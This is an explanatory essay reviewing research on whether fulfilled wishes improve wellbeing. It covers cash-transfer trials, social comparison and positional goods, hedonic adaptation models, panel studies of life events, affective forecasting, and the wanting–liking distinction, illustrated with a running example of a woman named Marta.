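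In the first year of the American payments, recipients reported less distress, fewer problems affording food, and almost 0.1 SD less stress than the control group. Life satisfaction and the balance of good and bad feelings also improved. By the second year the gains in wellbeing were smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end the estimates were slightly negative, though compatible with no effect. The limit of 0.03 SD in the table mostly reflects the later years, because the researchers gave more weight to surveys near the end of the programme.

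The recipients spent more, especially on everyday goods and services, and worked one or two fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much, so household income from other sources fell by 28 cents for every dollar received. Recipients saved little, and their debts rose by $1,000 to $2,000 relative to the control group. Miller and colleagues note that recipients also paid more in rent, which they may have had trouble keeping up as the cash payments neared their end.

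Eva Vivalt, one of the economists who ran the trial, thinks people may have got used to the money. Vivalt's *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* also lists several other explanations. Recipients may have hoped for bigger changes in their lives and been disappointed. Spending more can bring new problems, for instance when a thief breaks into a newly bought car. Incomes rose in both groups, so $1,000 a month became a smaller boost. Cash may also have been unusually helpful in the first year, which coincided with the worst of the pandemic. The trial was not designed to separate these explanations.

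Vivalt adds that nobody was seen turning the money down. Someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want could therefore count the payments as a benefit, since they let people buy things and take time off. But a hedonist would find little lasting benefit in the same results.

In Germany, life satisfaction was 0.43 SD higher among recipients than in the control group over the three years. On an index that combines mental health, life satisfaction and a sense of purpose, the effect was 0.38 SD during the programme and still 0.36 SD a year and a half after the last payment. But the effect on recipients' satisfaction with their income fell from 0.68 SD after six months to 0.35 SD at the end of the programme, and was no longer statistically significant once the payments had stopped.

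The Germans, like the Swedish lottery winners, seem to have got used to having more money while keeping most of its benefits. They saved about a third of the money, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that these habits and savings outlasted the payments, although this part of their analysis was exploratory.

The gap between the two countries is unlikely to be due to chance. The low end of the German interval for mental health, 0.16 SD, is more than five times the highest value that fits the American data. Poverty doesn't explain the gap either, since the Americans started out poorer and should have gained more. Bohmann and colleagues point out that their recipients lived alone and could decide how to use the money, whereas the American payments went into households of three. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and a stronger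 safety net, so a sudden bill was less likely to cancel the gains.

The German control group may also have been disappointed. More than two million people had applied, and the controls knew they had missed out on €43,200. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.11 SD during the programme, while the recipients' rose by 0.31 SD. Even if disappointment caused all of that fall, nearly three quarters of the difference between the groups would remain.

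One-off payments in the United States have helped recipients less. In *How effective is more money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave people in poverty $2,000, $500 or nothing, and surveyed them one, six and fifteen weeks later. The recipients spent more but did not report better finances, health or psychological wellbeing. The researchers' preferred explanation is that getting some money, but not enough, made people think more about what they still could not afford.

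### What happens to the neighbours

A grant to one person can also help others. The German recipients gave 7 to 8% of their money to family, friends and charities. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (2025) that American parents who received $1,000 a month spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

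But people also judge their lives partly by looking at those around them, which psychologists call social comparison. If Marta's neighbours all get richer, she might rate her own life lower even though she has lost nothing. When a trial's control group lives next door to the recipients, this would make the grants look more beneficial than they are, because part of the measured gain would come from the controls feeling worse.

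Evidence from Kenya is mixed. Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro found that when GiveDirectly made some villagers richer, their neighbours became less satisfied with their lives, especially those who had received nothing. The neighbours did not become measurably more stressed or depressed, and the dissatisfaction weakened with time. Egger and colleagues found no such harm in a later and much larger trial, in which more than 10,000 households received about $1,000 each. Prices barely rose, and because recipients spent much of the money locally, households that had received nothing also spent more. Their extra income may have offset any envy.

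In an earlier version of their review, McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2021) looked at the studies that had measured non-recipients' wellbeing. Two of the studies found negative effects, but the average effect was close to zero. Neighbours' losses therefore seem unlikely to cancel out recipients' gains in general, though they might in particular villages.

The Dutch Postcode Lottery offers a cleaner test in a rich country. Each week it draws a postcode, which covers about 20 homes, and everyone there who bought a ticket wins €12,500 per ticket. One of them also wins a BMW. Neighbours without a ticket get nothing, and they know they would have won with one. Peter Kuhn and colleagues surveyed households about six months after the draw and compared non-players in winning postcodes with non-players elsewhere.

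The winners' neighbours spent more on cars. They may have wanted to keep up, or seeing the new cars may have given them the idea. Yet Kuhn and colleagues found no effect on the neighbours' happiness or the winners', though their estimate for the winners was imprecise. So the study is better evidence that windfalls change what neighbours buy than that they have no effect on anyone's happiness.

Data on whole countries don't settle the matter. David Bartram found that rising inequality in wealthy countries between 1990 and 2019 was associated with higher life satisfaction among richer people, lower life satisfaction among poorer people and a slight fall in the average, according to the University of Leicester's *Economic inequality is not "bad for everyone", new research shows*. Social comparison could explain this pattern, but so could an actual decline in poorer people's circumstances. A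 meta-analysis in *Nature*, quoted in Slashdot's *Economic Inequality Does Not Equate To Poor Well-Being or Mental Health*, found that people in more unequal places did not on average report lower wellbeing.

### When everyone's wish is granted

Some goods, such as the best view in a building or first place in a queue, are scarce by nature, so one person can get them only if someone else doesn't. Economists call these positional goods, and wishes for them can backfire even when nobody is envious.

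Suppose Marta is one of ten people applying for the only affordable flat near her office. The flat would add 100 points to the wellbeing of whoever gets it. The landlord picks at random, so each applicant gains 10 points on average. Now suppose an applicant can put together a dossier of references and bank statements. This takes two tedious evenings, which lower the applicant's wellbeing by 4 points, and makes the landlord twice as likely to pick that applicant as one without a dossier.

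| Who prepares a dossier | Marta's chance of getting the flat | Marta's expected points, minus her effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Only Marta | 2 in 11 | 18.2 − 4 = 14.2 |
| Everyone except Marta | 1 in 19 | 5.3 |
| Everyone | 1 in 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

Marta is better off with a dossier whatever the others do. The same is true of the other nine, so all ten prepare one, and each ends up with 6 points instead of 10. Together they have spent twenty tedious evenings, and there is still only one flat. If an assistant compiled the dossiers with no effort from anyone, each person would have 10 points again, the same as if nobody had asked for one.

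Social media may be a real case of this kind. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students stated their price for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers might carry out the students' choices, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. Judged by these answers alone, both apps are worth a good deal to their users.

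Users were then asked about a different choice, in which the other students would leave too. On average, they were willing to pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Many of them were using a product they wished did not exist. A likely reason is that anyone who leaves a platform while their friends stay misses what those friends post and talk about, which is no longer a problem if everybody leaves.

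These prices do not measure wellbeing, so the students could be wrong about how they would feel without the apps. College students may also be more afraid of missing out than older people. But even a student who knew exactly what TikTok was doing to campus life could want to keep their account as long as everyone else did. An assistant that considered only one student's wishes at a time, even informed ones, could help each of them stay on a platform that most of them would pay to be rid of.

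## How the effect of a fulfilled wish fades

Even when a granted wish leaves nobody else worse off, its benefit may not last. The evidence on money is mixed. Gains in wellbeing lasted among Swedish lottery winners but faded among Americans who received monthly payments. Psychologists have also studied whether the effects of marriage, jobs, homes and disability last, and have proposed several reasons why these effects fade.

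### Four ways for a rating to fall back

In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) use the term for any process that weakens the long-term emotional effect of good or bad circumstances. If Marta rated her life at 8 just after a pay rise and rates it at 7 two years later, at least four different things could explain the drop.

She may have habituated, meaning that her emotional response to something constant has weakened. The first few payslips delighted her, and now she doesn't open them. (A chatbot's warmth could wear off in the same way.)

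Or she may be comparing her life with a new high point. Since her employer put her up in a grand hotel, the guest house where she has always spent her summers has seemed shabby. Brickman suspected that winning the lottery makes ordinary pleasures such as breakfast less enjoyable in the same way.

Her aspirations may also have grown. She enjoys her flat as much as ever, but she now wants one like her colleagues', so the gap between what she has and what she wants is as wide as it was before her pay rise.

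She may instead feel exactly as good as when she answered 8 but give a lower number, because she has since met people whose lives seem far better than hers and now reserves the 8 for them. Psychologists call this scale norming.

A hedonist would count habituation as a loss. A desire theorist need not count it as one as long as Marta still wants the salary, but would worry about rising aspirations, because they leave more of her desires unfulfilled. Neither would count scale norming as a loss.

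These processes also differ in what they make people want next. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a prisoner so miserable in a seven-foot cell that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. Once he gets used to the small cell, he suffers less, but the two extra feet now matter to him a great deal. If he had simply gone numb, he would also suffer less, but he would not care about the bigger cell. In their other example, a graduate student living on $10,000 a year sees little difference between starting salaries of $60,000 and $65,000. A few years later, when she earns $60,000, she may be willing to move away from her friends for another $5,000.

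If granting a wish raises the level someone is used to, it can make the next small wish feel more urgent. If it only dulls their feelings, they may stop asking. *Is Lasting Change Possible?* (Armenta, Jacobs Bao and colleagues, 2014) uses "hedonic adaptation" only for the change in level and treats the dulling as separate, so two studies that use the term may be about different things.

### A simple model

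Let x stand for how good a person's circumstances are, a for the reference level they are used to, and h for how they feel. Then

h = x − a

and each year a moves a fraction k of the way towards x. Frederick and Loewenstein present a widely used model of this form, with different letters.

Suppose a wish improves Marta's circumstances from 0 to 10, and k is 0.5. In the first year her reference level is still 0, so she feels 10 points better. The next year her reference level moves halfway to 10, so she feels 5 points better. The year after, it covers half the remaining distance and reaches 7.5, so she feels 2.5 points better. If k were 0.1, nearly half of the original feeling would remain after seven years.

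The same rule produces contrast effects. In Frederick and Loewenstein's example, k is 0.5 and each period is a day. Someone who is used to 3 hours of sunshine a day gets 5 hours on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday, 4 on Thursday and 5 on Friday. Five hours feels good on Tuesday (+2) but disappointing on Friday (−1), because Wednesday's 12 hours raised the reference level.

Some things stay pleasant even after people get used to them. An average pizza still tastes good, but an average exam grade pleases hardly anyone. Frederick and Loewenstein account for this by adding a constant to the formula. If 4 of Marta's 10 points never fade, she feels 10 points in the first year (4 + 6), 7 in the second (4 + 3), and 5.5 in the third (4 + 1.5).

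| Year | One gain of 10, all of which fades | One gain of 10, of which 4 never fades | A new gain of 10 every year, all of which fades | A gain of 10 withdrawn after full adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 15 | −5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 4.75 | 18.75 | −1.25 |
| Long run | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 |

Repeatedly fulfilling wishes makes a person feel better, but only up to a limit. Each year a fraction k of the feeling fades, and a new gain g is added. The feeling, h, stops growing when the new gain equals the amount that fades, at h = g/k, or 20 in this example. After ten years of gains, Marta's circumstances are 100 points better than at the start, but she feels only about 0.6 points better than she did after five years. If the gains stop, the 20 points fade too.

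Losing a gain is painful because people have adapted to it, which is also why keeping it becomes dull. Once Marta's reference level has reached 10, returning to her old circumstances makes her feel 10 points worse than she did in them before the wish. Opponent-process theory, which the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974, predicts a similar reaction for a different reason. It holds that the body counteracts a strong feeling, and that the counter-reaction outlasts whatever caused the feeling. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, illustrate this with a new couple who are happy all evening and miserable just after they part.

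Complete fading alone does not make a wish harmful, though. In this model, the reference level rises each year by k times that year's feeling, so the feelings from a gain of 10 add up to 10/k, or 20 points. Marta has a few better years and then feels as she would have without the wish. Even if she later loses the gain, the bad feelings add up to −20 and cancel the good ones.

She ends up worse off overall if she adapts to the loss more slowly than she did to the gain, an asymmetry that Strahilevitz and Loewenstein have proposed. If k is 0.25 for losses, the bad feelings add up to −40. She can also end up worse off without losing anything, if the wish has a drawback that doesn't fade. Suppose the new job makes her lonely, which keeps her 3 points lower every year, while her pleasure in the salary fades as in the first column. She then feels 7 points better in the first year, 2 points better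 in the second and half a point worse in the third, and eventually she is 3 points worse off permanently.

Real reference levels don't always follow this pattern. Frederick and Loewenstein cite the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution and felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing everything with what they had once owned.

### From the treadmill to the set point

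Brickman and Campbell (1971), in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, applied this way of thinking to happiness and called the result a hedonic treadmill. They offered no new data on how happy people were. Luhmann and Intelisano explain that, in this theory, every gain raises the reference level until people feel neutral again, so only constant new gains could keep anyone happy. Brickman and Campbell also inferred that the happiest adults would be those with moderately unhappy childhoods, because their reference levels would be low.

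But most people feel better than neutral. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) reports that in about three quarters of the samples in one review, people felt good more than they felt bad. Some people are also consistently happier than others. In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen suggested that each person returns to a set point, a largely inherited level of happiness. From data on twins, they estimated that genes account for 80% of the differences between people in the stable part of their wellbeing, and wrote that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller.

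That 80% leaves out the ups and downs in wellbeing. For wellbeing measured at any one time, Luhmann and Intelisano put the average heritability estimate at 30 to 40%. Circumstances can also change a trait that genes strongly influence. Height is highly heritable, but better-fed generations still grew taller.

Diener and colleagues kept the idea of a set point but revised it heavily. They argued that set points are usually positive, can move, and differ between people and between components of wellbeing such as mood and life satisfaction. They also argued that some people adapt to an event that changes others permanently. Part of their evidence came from a German survey that followed people for 17 years. Between the first five years and the last five, life satisfaction changed significantly for 24% of respondents, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9%. Set-point theory therefore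 describes most people fairly well, but not all.

### Marriage, children and lost jobs

The best way to test whether an event's effect fades is to follow the same people from before the event until years after it. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) did this in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, using the German survey for 1984 to 2003, which asked people every year to rate their lives from 0 to 10. They compared each person's ratings after an event with their ratings at other times, and adjusted for age, income, health and other circumstances. The table gives the estimated differences in points, for men and then for women.

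| Event | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marriage | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Birth of a child | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Death of a spouse | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |
| Layoff | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |
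| Unemployment (people still out of work) | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |

The boost from a wedding is gone by the third year. For men married at least five years, the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to +0.03, so a lasting gain of even a tenth of a point is unlikely. Having a child brought no lasting boost either. Mothers had a small rise in the first year, but then both parents had a small dip.

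Unemployment is the exception. Men who were still unemployed after five years gave ratings about half a point lower than in years when they were outside the labour force, and about three quarters of a point lower than in years when they had a job. The result for women is unclear because the estimate for five years or more rests on only 33 observations and is consistent with both a full recovery and no recovery. The layoff figures look better because they include people who soon found other work, and because Clark and colleagues adjusted for whether people currently had a job.

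Estimates of how long people take to recover depend heavily on the statistical model. Diener and Lucas co-wrote both papers, which used the same German survey. In the 2006 paper, recovery from the death of a spouse took about eight years and was not quite complete, and people did not fully recover from divorce. In the 2008 paper, most of the effect of a spouse's death had gone after two years, and people recovered completely from both events. It would therefore be unwise to rely on any exact number of years.

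People also differ widely from the average. Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed over 24,000 people for 15 years in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* and found such differences in how they reacted to marriage. According to Diener and colleagues, those who reacted most positively tended to stay above their old level of happiness for many years, while others suffered a lasting decline. People who were initially less satisfied tended to gain more, perhaps because happier people already had plenty of support from friends and family.

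The results also depend on the measure. According to Armenta and colleagues, a 2012 meta-analysis by Luhmann, Hofmann, Eid and Lucas found that life satisfaction rises after the birth of a child and then quickly falls back, while parents have fewer positive emotions at first and more as time goes on. The benefit of a fulfilled wish for a child might therefore appear to fade when measured by life satisfaction but grow slowly when measured by positive emotions.

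### The wedding and the partner

Later work is more encouraging about marriage. Yap, Anusic and Lucas compared people who married with similar people who did not. As in earlier studies, the newlyweds returned to their old level of life satisfaction. But the unmarried group's satisfaction declined over the same years, so the married people remained more satisfied. Luhmann and Intelisano conclude that marriage gave people a lasting boost while life satisfaction was generally declining. In the terms used for Marta's move, the newlyweds ended up no better off than before, but better off than they would have been without the wedding.

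The measured effect of marriage also depends on the starting point. Many couples live together for years before they marry, and the year before the wedding is unusually happy. In the analysis by Clark and colleagues, men were already 0.32 points more satisfied in that year. A study that uses this period as its baseline will understate the later gain. Schimmack's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter that reassesses this research, cites a study in which single Germans became happier when they moved in with a partner and happier still around the wedding. They then fell back to how happy they had been while living together, rather than how happy they had been when single.

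Schimmack also found that Germans who had a partner throughout an eight-year period averaged 7.27 for life satisfaction, compared with 6.70 for those who had none. Happier people may find partners more easily, so the half-point gap probably overstates what a partner adds. Still, the excitement of a wedding seems to fade much faster than the benefit of having a partner.

### Jobs, homes and money

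Armenta and colleagues describe a study that closely matches Marta's wish for a better job, in which Boswell, Boudreau and Tichy followed managers who won a promotion or left for another employer. Job satisfaction was low before the change, jumped just after it, and fell back to the old level within a year. Managers who changed jobs several times repeated the cycle each time. This looks a lot like the model with a high k. However, job satisfaction is only one part of wellbeing, and people who move when they are unusually fed up might have recovered somewhat anyway.

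Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga studied a randomised experiment in which some very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay received prefabricated houses to replace their cardboard and tin shacks. Schimmack reports that these families became much more satisfied with their homes, and that this gain lasted. They also became more satisfied with their quality of life, but that gain had disappeared within about 28 months. Similarly, Germans who moved to homes they liked better had a lasting rise in satisfaction with their housing, but their life satisfaction barely changed.

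The families were still satisfied with their houses, so they had not simply got used to them. Schimmack thinks that people stop noticing a good house and so forget about it when they rate their lives as a whole. On this explanation, the house still makes daily life better, but the general ratings don't reflect it. Housing may instead have little effect on wellbeing once the novelty is over. A dry floor is surely worth something even to a family that notices it only when asked, so it would be rash to conclude from the general ratings alone that the houses did no lasting good.

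Money is harder to classify. In *Explaining Happiness*, Easterlin (2003) argues that people adapt more to income than to family life or health, and therefore spend too much time earning. In early support of this, Bernard van Praag found that people who had earned more in the past gave a higher figure for a "good" or "sufficient" income. But the lasting gains of the Swedish lottery winners and the German cash recipients count against Easterlin's view.

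Using a gain in varied ways may slow the fading. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a theory in which people adapt more slowly to a change if it keeps bringing varied experiences and they continue to appreciate it. Someone who spends a pay rise only on restaurant dinners would tire of it sooner than someone who spends it on many things. In a one-week experiment, people who gave up chocolate savoured it more afterwards than people who did not. If larger pleasures work the same way, an assistant that grants every small wish at once could make each one less enjoyable.

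### Costs that do not fade

A fulfilled wish can do harm if its drawbacks outlast its pleasures, and noise is one drawback that people fail to get used to. Frederick and Loewenstein describe interviews with people who lived near a new highway. Four months after it opened, 30% thought they would never adjust to the noise, and a year later 52% thought so. Students in noisy dormitories were more annoyed at the end of the year than at the start. A flat on a busy road could therefore be a worse choice than it seems at first, even if the rooms are lovely.

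Serious disability also has lasting effects. Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Diener and colleagues report that those with an official rating of 100% disabled were 1.20 SD less satisfied with their lives than before, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to below about 88% of it. Diener and colleagues saw very little adaptation in these data, while Armenta and colleagues describe a partial recovery.

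Schimmack points out that many people in this study were old and their health was still getting worse, so they may have been adapting to one problem while others arrived. He also discusses a study by Bogart, which found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later, even those who had lived with it for decades. If time alone brought adaptation, the gap should have closed. People who become disabled as adults may be comparing their lives with the plans they made before, and time does not necessarily end that comparison.

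### Real fading and changed answers

A single rating cannot show whether someone feels different or has only changed how they use the scale, which is known as scale norming. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of people with paralysed limbs who rate their happiness at 80 out of 100, the same as everyone else. They may be as happy as everyone else, or they may be comparing themselves with other paralysed people or with their own despair just after the accident. After a fulfilled wish the error would go the other way. Someone whose standards have risen will give a lower number for the same feeling, so the benefit would seem to fade faster than it does.

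One check is to ask how much of the time people feel good or bad, instead of how good they feel. Comparisons can change how bad something seems, but they rarely make a bad thing seem good. For example, people do not rate losing $50 at cards as good even if they usually lose more. But people still have to decide what counts as feeling good. Frederick and Loewenstein note that a newlywed who says today is not a good day might feel better than a chemotherapy patient who says today is a good day.

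In a 1974 experiment by Krupat, people who had already been through something threatening rated a new situation as less threatening. Their skin also conducted less electricity, a sign that their bodies were reacting less, so the change was not only in how they used the rating scale.

Dar, Ariely and Frenk asked injured veterans to hold a finger in water at 48°C. Veterans with severe past injuries took 10.1 seconds to call it painful, compared with 4.7 seconds for those with milder injuries. They also kept the finger in for 58 seconds, compared with 27. This suggests that the severely injured veterans felt less pain, although they may just have been more willing to put up with it.

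Physical measures do not always match what people report. In one study, prisoners in more crowded prisons had sweatier palms, a sign of stress, but did not describe their surroundings as more crowded. They may have got used to the crowding in how they judged it but not in how their bodies responded to it.

All these experiments concern threat, pain and stress, so they cannot show how much of the decline after a wedding or a pay rise is real. The panel studies give a limited clue, because men who stayed unemployed for years had as much time as newlyweds to change how they used the scale, yet their ratings stayed low. Scale norming could explain the whole difference between the two groups only if people do it after getting married but not after losing their jobs.

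## Whether people want what will make their lives better

A pleasure that fades can still be worth asking for. Someone who expects a new car to be fun for a month, and pays what a month of fun is worth to them, hasn't made a mistake. But people may expect the fun to last for years. They may also crave things they will barely enjoy, or want things for reasons that have little to do with their own wellbeing.

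### Predictions about tenure

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), one of the best-known studies of it, surveyed assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. After some years, the university either gives an assistant professor tenure (a permanent post) or refuses it. Thirty-three of them predicted how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times in the ten years after each outcome. Another 67 people who had already been through the decision reported how happy they were.

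| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | People reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got tenure, years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Failed to get it, years 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Got tenure, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| Failed to get it, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points to their happiness over the first five years, but the actual difference was about 0.5. They overestimated how happy they would be with tenure by 0.66 points and how unhappy they would be without it by 1.29 points, so about two thirds of their error was about not getting what they wished for.

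Only seven people had recently failed to get tenure, so the actual difference is very uncertain. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about −0.7 to +1.7 points. Tenure could have mattered a good deal, but probably less than the assistant professors expected.

However, different people made the predictions and reported the results. If those who most dreaded failure worked hardest to avoid it, the people who failed would mostly be those who minded less. To compare predictions and results from the same people, Gilbert and his colleagues also questioned 57 voters on the day of the 1994 election for governor of Texas and telephoned them a month later, though they reached only 25. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected their happiness to be 4.07 but reported 5.33.

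People predicted the effects of good events more accurately than those of bad ones. In a survey of students, those without a partner expected their happiness to be 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had been in one for up to six months averaged 5.91. Students who had never been through a break-up expected their happiness to be 3.89 two months after one, but those with a recent break-up averaged 5.42. Across the three studies, Gilbert and colleagues found that people overestimated the effects of bad events by roughly 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations (r = 0.38 to 0.41) and those of good events by roughly 0.04 to 0.24 (r = 0.02 to 0.12).

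People may ask for the wrong things mainly because they are too afraid of going without them. Marta, for example, might take the job four hours away because she thinks that if she refused it, she would regret it for years, when she would have stopped thinking about it by the summer.

### Why predictions go wrong

One common cause of error is focalism, which means thinking too much about one event and too little about everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win but think only about the game, forgetting that they will also have deadlines at work and a car to get fixed. Marta might likewise picture getting her first big payslip without picturing the rest of that day.

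Gilbert and his colleagues were more interested in what they called immune neglect. People are good at making the best of bad news, but they do it without noticing, so they don't expect to do it next time. Before the Texas election, supporters of the losing candidate rated George Bush, the eventual winner, at 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor. A month after he won, they rated him at 3.60. They had not expected this change, and his performance as governor could not explain it because he had not yet taken office.

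The researchers then tested this explanation in the laboratory. In one experiment, students received an unflattering assessment of their personalities from either a computer program or a team of highly skilled clinicians. A computer's assessment is easier to dismiss, so people who think well of themselves should recover from it faster. In this and two other experiments, people did not foresee that it would matter how easily they could explain the bad news away.

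Immune neglect would also account for the smaller errors about good events, since people have no reason to explain good news away. Other causes of error apply to both good and bad events. People may misjudge what an event will involve, or fail to foresee how much they will get used to it.

### Whether the question causes the error

Some of these errors may come from the way researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, people first imagine an event, such as their candidate winning an election, and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they report how happy they are in general, and the researchers don't mention the election. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to mean "How happy will you feel about the election?". If so, people predict how they will feel about the election but later report how they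 feel overall.

They tested this with 394 students before and after the 2008 American presidential election. Supporters of John McCain, who lost, predicted that they would be unhappy if Barack Obama won. Those who later reported how they felt in general were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted. Those who reported how they felt about the result were about as unhappy as they had predicted, with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

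In a follow-up, the researchers asked other students how they had understood the question about feelings in general. Between 75% and 81% thought it was about the election.

A clearer question reduced the error but did not remove it. Students predicted how happy they would be in general if they got a lower exam grade than they expected. Those who answered the usual question and then got such a grade were wrong by an average of 1.94 points on a nine-point scale. Other students first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Their average error was 0.63 points.

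Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, with 9,870 participants in total. People overestimated how much events would affect their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked, after a delay, how they felt in general. When researchers asked how they felt about the event itself, the overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations after a delay and about zero immediately after the event.

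Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis left out contrary studies, miscoded others and merged conditions meant to have opposite effects. With these corrected, people overestimated even how strongly they would feel about the event itself, by 0.53 SD after a delay and by 0.35 or 0.50 SD immediately afterwards.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded only the studies that contradicted their view. They also described a new experiment in which some people read the summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, while others read the full article. Immediately afterwards, the readers of the full article felt almost as bad as the first group had predicted, but those who then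 watched a neutral two-minute video felt much better than predicted, by 1.06 SD.

Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change how they feel in general, and that prediction matters most for a wish. Marta could be right that thinking about her salary will delight her but wrong about how happy it will make her overall, because she will seldom think about it. But Levine's experiments suggest that the usual studies exaggerate the error, perhaps by a lot.

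### Predicting life satisfaction five years ahead

The German household survey avoids the problem of wording because it asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years, without mentioning any event. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) used more than 180,000 yearly responses from 1991 to 2004 to compare the satisfaction people predicted just after a major event with their actual satisfaction five years later.

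People who had lost a husband or wife underestimated their future life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points on a 0 to 10 scale. People who had recently lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, while those who had just married were too optimistic.

Odermatt and Stutzer explain part of this error with a simple model. Let N be how satisfied people are with a situation now, and L how satisfied they will be with the same situation later. Their prediction is then

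P = αN + (1 − α)L

where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0, people fully foresee how they will adapt, and if it is 1, they expect to feel the way they feel now. A newlywed who is at 8 now and will be at 7 in five years predicts 7.4 if α is 0.4, which is 0.4 points too high.

A second kind of error is misjudging what will happen. A widow may be too pessimistic because she underestimates her chance of finding a new partner. To separate the two, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people whose situation stayed the same for at least five years. Those who were widowed, disabled or married still made errors of about the same size and in the same direction, so some of the error seems to come from failing to foresee adaptation.

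Experience may help a little. People who had married or lost a job before tended to make smaller errors the next time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People made all these predictions after they had married, so the predictions don't show what they expected when they were deciding whether to marry. Someone can also expect too much of marriage and still be right to marry, because a good choice depends on knowing which option is better, and people can know that even if they exaggerate the difference.

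Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 people in Australia predict each evening how they would feel the next day, then report their feelings throughout that day. On average, they overestimated their good feelings by only 2 to 3 points out of 100. They were generally right about which days would be good, but they expected those days to stand out more than they did. When someone predicted that tomorrow would be 10 points better than usual, it turned out to be about 3 points better.

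People can choose badly when they exaggerate the effects of one side of a trade-off more than those of the other. University of Basel's *Happiness research* (2019), a summary of Odermatt and Stutzer's published paper, warns of this risk because people get used to material goods more easily than to social circumstances. Suppose Marta expects a higher salary to add 1 point to her life satisfaction and living farther from her friends to take away 0.8. If the salary adds only 0.3 points in the long run and the distance takes away 0.7, she will lose 0.4 points instead of gaining the 0.2 she expected.

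### Wanting something without liking it

People can also pursue something they know they won't enjoy. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain this by separating wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure a person gets from it. Their research began with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many scientists in the 1980s believed was the source of pleasure.

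Berridge and Robinson tested whether dopamine produces pleasure by using a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. But when the researchers dripped sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats do. They seemed to like sugar as much as before, even though they no longer did anything to get it.

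Berridge and other colleagues later tested the opposite case in mice with a mutation that left about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. These mice went after a sweet reward more eagerly, but their faces showed no sign that they enjoyed it more.

Some of the evidence in people comes from drugs for Parkinson's disease that imitate dopamine. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients and reported in 2010 that 17% of those taking such drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, compared with 7% of those not taking them. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, however. The researchers also did not measure how much the patients enjoyed gambling or shopping, so the study is better evidence that dopamine drives people to seek things than that people seek them without pleasure.

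An experiment by Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv, also from 2010, is closer to an everyday wish. Failing to win a prize seems to have made people want it more but like it less. They were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were also more likely to trade it away when they finally got it.

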